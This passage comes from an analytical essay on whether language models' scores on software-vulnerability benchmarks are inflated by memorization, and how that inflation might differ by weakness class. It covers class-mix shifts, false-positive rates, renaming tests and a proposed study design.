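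But the private injection results rest on only 10 flaws. GPT-4o found seven of them, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Its precision implies four false alarms. If it had found six flaws with the same four false alarms, its F1 would have been 0.60, a 3-point drop instead of a 3-point improvement. GPT-4o also had the largest gap between the groups in how far recall fell, at 34 points, but a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from −4 to 72.

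The access control comparison has more cases, 46 public and 25 private, but the two groups may contain different kinds of flaw. The private group could include pages that the wrong users can open, which have little in common with path traversal. Other research suggests that the kind of flaw affects how well models detect it. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) found that two simple ways of prompting a model worked well on path traversal and memory errors, where the code shows a visible pattern, but less well on access control, where the flaw depends on what a particular permission is supposed to mean. *VULPO* (2025), which trains a model to detect vulnerabilities, also reports that every model it evaluated did poorly on improper access control. Part of the 27-point drop could therefore have appeared even if no model had seen the public flaws.

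The researchers' split by date can't settle the matter either. It has only 9 recent access control cases and 10 recent injection cases, and they didn't report its results by group.

### When the mix of classes changes

Differences between classes can also distort a temporal split that ignores class. Suppose a model detects 60% of flaws in one class and 30% in another, whatever their age. The older test set is 70% first class and 30% second, and the newer set is the reverse:

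older score = 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 30 = 51%

newer score = 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 30 = 39%

The score falls by 12 points without any memorization. With two classes, the change equals the shift in the mix times the difference between the detection rates, here 0.40 × 30 points.

Real test sets do shift. In the Linux kernel benchmark CWE-Trace, Zibaeirad and Vieira sorted flaws into the broadest groups in the CWE catalogue:

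| Group | Before 2025 (314 CVEs) | 2025 (103 CVEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource lifetime, including use-after-free | 43.3% | 60.2% |
| Control flow | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Incorrect calculation | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| Access control | 8.9% | 0% |
| Coding standards | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| No current class | 12.1% | 0% |

If a model found resource-lifetime flaws 30 points more often than other flaws, this shift alone would raise its score on the newer set by about 5 points, enough to hide an equal amount of inflation. The effect on CWE-Trace's results was probably small, because most of the models it tested scored close to chance. The effect could be large on a benchmark where models do well on some classes and badly on others.

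The usual correction is to score each class separately, then combine the scores using the same class weights for both periods. In the invented example, using the older weights gives 51% for both sets, and the false drop disappears. But the correction needs cases of every class in both periods. CWE-Trace has 28 older access control flaws and no newer ones, so it can't show whether access control scores are inflated.

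The number of classes also affects scores. When the models had to name the class of each flaw, GPT-4.1-mini's ranking score rose from 5.8% on the older CVEs to 27.6% on the newer ones. (Each flaw earns 1 if the right class comes first in the model's list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the ranking score is the average.) Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of the rise to the newer set having 19 classes instead of 74. Ranking the classes at random would score about 6.6% with 74 classes and 18.7% with 19.

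### Classes that models always suspect

Models can also seem to excel at a famous class simply because they suspect it everywhere. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, ran Qwen3-8B on the small Java programs of the OWASP Benchmark. These are some of its results before any further training:

| Weakness class | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
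|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Command injection | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 88.2% | 76.6% |
| Weak encryption | 89.2% | 53.4% |
| Insecure cookie | 8.3% | 0% |

The model can hardly tell safe programs from vulnerable ones for SQL injection or command injection, even though its recall is very high in both classes. It does best on weak encryption. Memory of the test cases can't explain this pattern, because a model that remembered the answers would mark the safe programs as safe. It more likely associates database queries and system commands with danger.

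Further training on C and C++ programs raised Qwen3-8B's recall on insecure cookies from 8% to 97%, although the training data had no examples of that class. It also raised the share of safe programs flagged from 0% to 81%, because the model had become more likely to flag code in general. Qwen3-8B is small and the programs are artificial, so stronger models probably flag code less indiscriminately, but any comparison of classes needs safe code as well as vulnerable code.

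Documentation can also improve a model's results on a weakness class even if the model hasn't memorized the cases. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on VDISC, a 2018 dataset with labels for five weakness classes. On 15 older kernel flaws from those classes, each model correctly named the exact class for four or five more flaws than before fine-tuning. None of the models improved on other classes. The same pattern appeared on flaws from 2025, which a 2018 dataset can't contain. The models must therefore have learned something about the classes, though perhaps only to name those five more often.

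### Studies that come close

No published estimate of inflation by weakness class deserves much confidence. Several studies report scores by class, and others compare old flaws with new ones or original code with altered code, but none seems to do both with enough cases.

*VULPO* reports recall by class and, separately, tests models on 31 vulnerable-patched pairs from after their knowledge cutoffs. Dividing those pairs among even five classes would leave about six in each. *JavaVulBench* is much larger and records the class and date of every CVE, but its cutoff comparison used a 200-method sample and gives no results by class.

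Zibaeirad and Vieira give results by class for their 2025 flaws but not for the older ones. The models they tested named the exact class in 23.6% of their combined answers about out-of-bounds reads but only 2.9% of those about out-of-bounds writes, even though vuln.today lists more CVEs for writes. The totals suggest that 23 models judged just 14 reads and 6 writes, so a few unusual flaws could have produced the difference.

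The best recent test with altered code covers only memory-safety flaws. *RustMizan* (2026) took 42 CVEs from Rust programs and gave four 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both the original code and edited copies. The edits were neutral, such as new names and rewritten loops. The average F1 for identifying the faulty lines was 21.0% on the originals and only half a point lower on the copies. But in one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a CVE number and specific lines that weren't in the prompt.

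*RustMizan* also checked whether its edits could expose memorization. Training three open models on the original cases raised their F1 on those cases by 47 to 72 points, and the edits removed most of the gain. This makes the small change for the four 2026 models more informative, but that change still isn't evidence about SQL injection or path traversal.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on more types of task. They made small, increasingly strong changes to each prompt and used the largest drop in performance from one step to the next as a score, because they expected memorized answers to be more fragile. On CVEfixes, a dataset of real vulnerabilities and their fixes, all eight models scored below 0.1, while scores on some other security datasets exceeded 0.8. Djiré and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that the models generalize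 from CVEfixes rather than memorize it. But the performance of a model that does badly on the original prompts can't drop much further, so it would also score low. The results are also for whole datasets, not weakness classes.

A drop in performance after an edit can also vary by class for reasons unrelated to memory. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether misleading context changes a model's verdict on PrimeVul functions. Cues designed to create a halo effect, in which one impression influences an unrelated judgment, shifted recall by an average of 20 points for use-after-free flaws but only 5 for double frees, a closely related memory error. If renaming added or removed such cues, use-after-free could look more memorized because the cues affect models' verdicts on it more.

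*BenchGuard* addresses the question by studying overlap with the training data. Mahmud and colleagues drew their records from public vulnerability databases and gave less weight to training records that were near-copies or contained standard phrases. In the comparison described earlier, the gain vanished on records without overlap. They also injected overlapping data and separated the inflation into two mechanisms. A conventional machine-learning system trained on properly screened data beat a group of five neural models by over 13 points.

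This is good evidence that overlap can inflate scores on vulnerability records, but the paper's summary of its findings doesn't compare weakness classes. Such a comparison would need care, because short descriptions of SQL injection flaws often differ in little more than the product's name. A classifier can label a new description correctly because it resembles thousands of old ones. A tool that searches for near-copies would flag this resemblance as leakage, even though it would also help the classifier label next year's records.

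In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), which tested models on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, different models did best on different weakness classes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was strongest on out-of-bounds writes and null pointer errors, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was strongest on out-of-bounds reads. If public documentation were the main influence on scores, models trained on similar web data should tend to do best on the same classes. But scores were low throughout, so a few lucky answers could have determined each model's best classes.

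### Why class is hard to isolate

A flaw's class is related to nearly everything else that affects a score. SQL injection, for example, is often visible within a few lines, which makes it easy to detect and easy to teach, so it appears in more tutorials. Scores would therefore rise with the amount of documentation even if models had memorized nothing.

Weakness class is also tied to project. Use-after-free flaws occur in languages such as C and C++, and so in the Linux kernel, which had more CVEs in 2025 than any other product, according to the news site The Stack (unrelated to the code collection of the same name). A model may do better on use-after-free flaws just because it was trained on a lot of material about the kernel. Class is tied to age as well, because the mix of classes changes over time, and older flaws have had longer to accumulate write-ups.

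*JavaVulBench* shows that familiarity with a project and with a class can both matter. Besides the random and project-based splits described earlier, the researchers tried one that kept whole families of weaknesses out of training:

| Model | Random split, F1 | New projects, F1 | New weakness families, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.159 |
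| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.118 |

UniXcoder and CodeBERT lost more performance on unfamiliar projects than on unfamiliar weakness classes, while GraphCodeBERT showed the reverse. The test sets also differ, so even these gaps don't isolate the effect of project or class.

### A test that could separate them

The CWE catalogue listed 956 weaknesses in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that vulnerability datasets cover them very unevenly. A practical study would have to choose a few classes, perhaps SQL injection, path traversal, out-of-bounds read and missing authorization. Two people should check every label, because a wrong class would put the case in the wrong group. The design would need these parts:

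| Part of the design | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of old and new cases in each class | A changing mix of classes |
| Cases matched on code length, project fame and whether an ordinary scanner finds the flaw | Differences in difficulty and familiarity |
| Obscure, moderately known and famous cases within each class | Confusing the size of a class with publicity for one case |
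| Copies with different but equally informative names | Code that the model recognizes |
| A patched version of every case | A habit of flagging everything in a class |
| An open model deliberately trained on some of the cases | Edits that fail to expose memory |

Renaming may disguise code better in some weakness classes than in others. A database function such as Java's `executeQuery` has to keep its name, so renamed SQL injection code might stay recognizable when renamed memory-handling code doesn't. Repeating *RustMizan*'s training experiment for each class would show whether this happens.

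Researchers would measure publicity for each case by counting the web pages that explained the flaw before the model's cutoff and the copies of the vulnerable function in public code collections. Within each class, they could then apply the double comparison described earlier, subtracting the effect of renaming on new code from its effect on old code.

The main obstacle is sample size. With 100 old and 100 new flaws, the double comparison had a standard error of about 6.5 points. Comparing two classes raises that to about 9 points. To detect a 10-point difference in inflation between two classes 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly 660 old and 660 new flaws in each class. At CyberGym's rate of about 16 usable new cases a month, collecting 660 new memory errors would take more than three years. Cross-site scripting is more common, with over 8,000 CVEs in 2025, but only those with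 public source code and a clear fix would be usable.

An easier version would compare famous and obscure flaws within the same class. If renaming lowers scores by 20 points on famous path traversal flaws and 8 points on equally hard obscure ones, the extra 12 points are probably due to memory. The obscure flaws serve as the control, so this version needs no flaws from after the cutoff, but the estimate will be too low if models have memorized some of them too. Each class has few famous cases, so researchers would have to pool several classes. If publicity then predicted the drop equally well in all of them, there would be little reason to think the class itself mattered.
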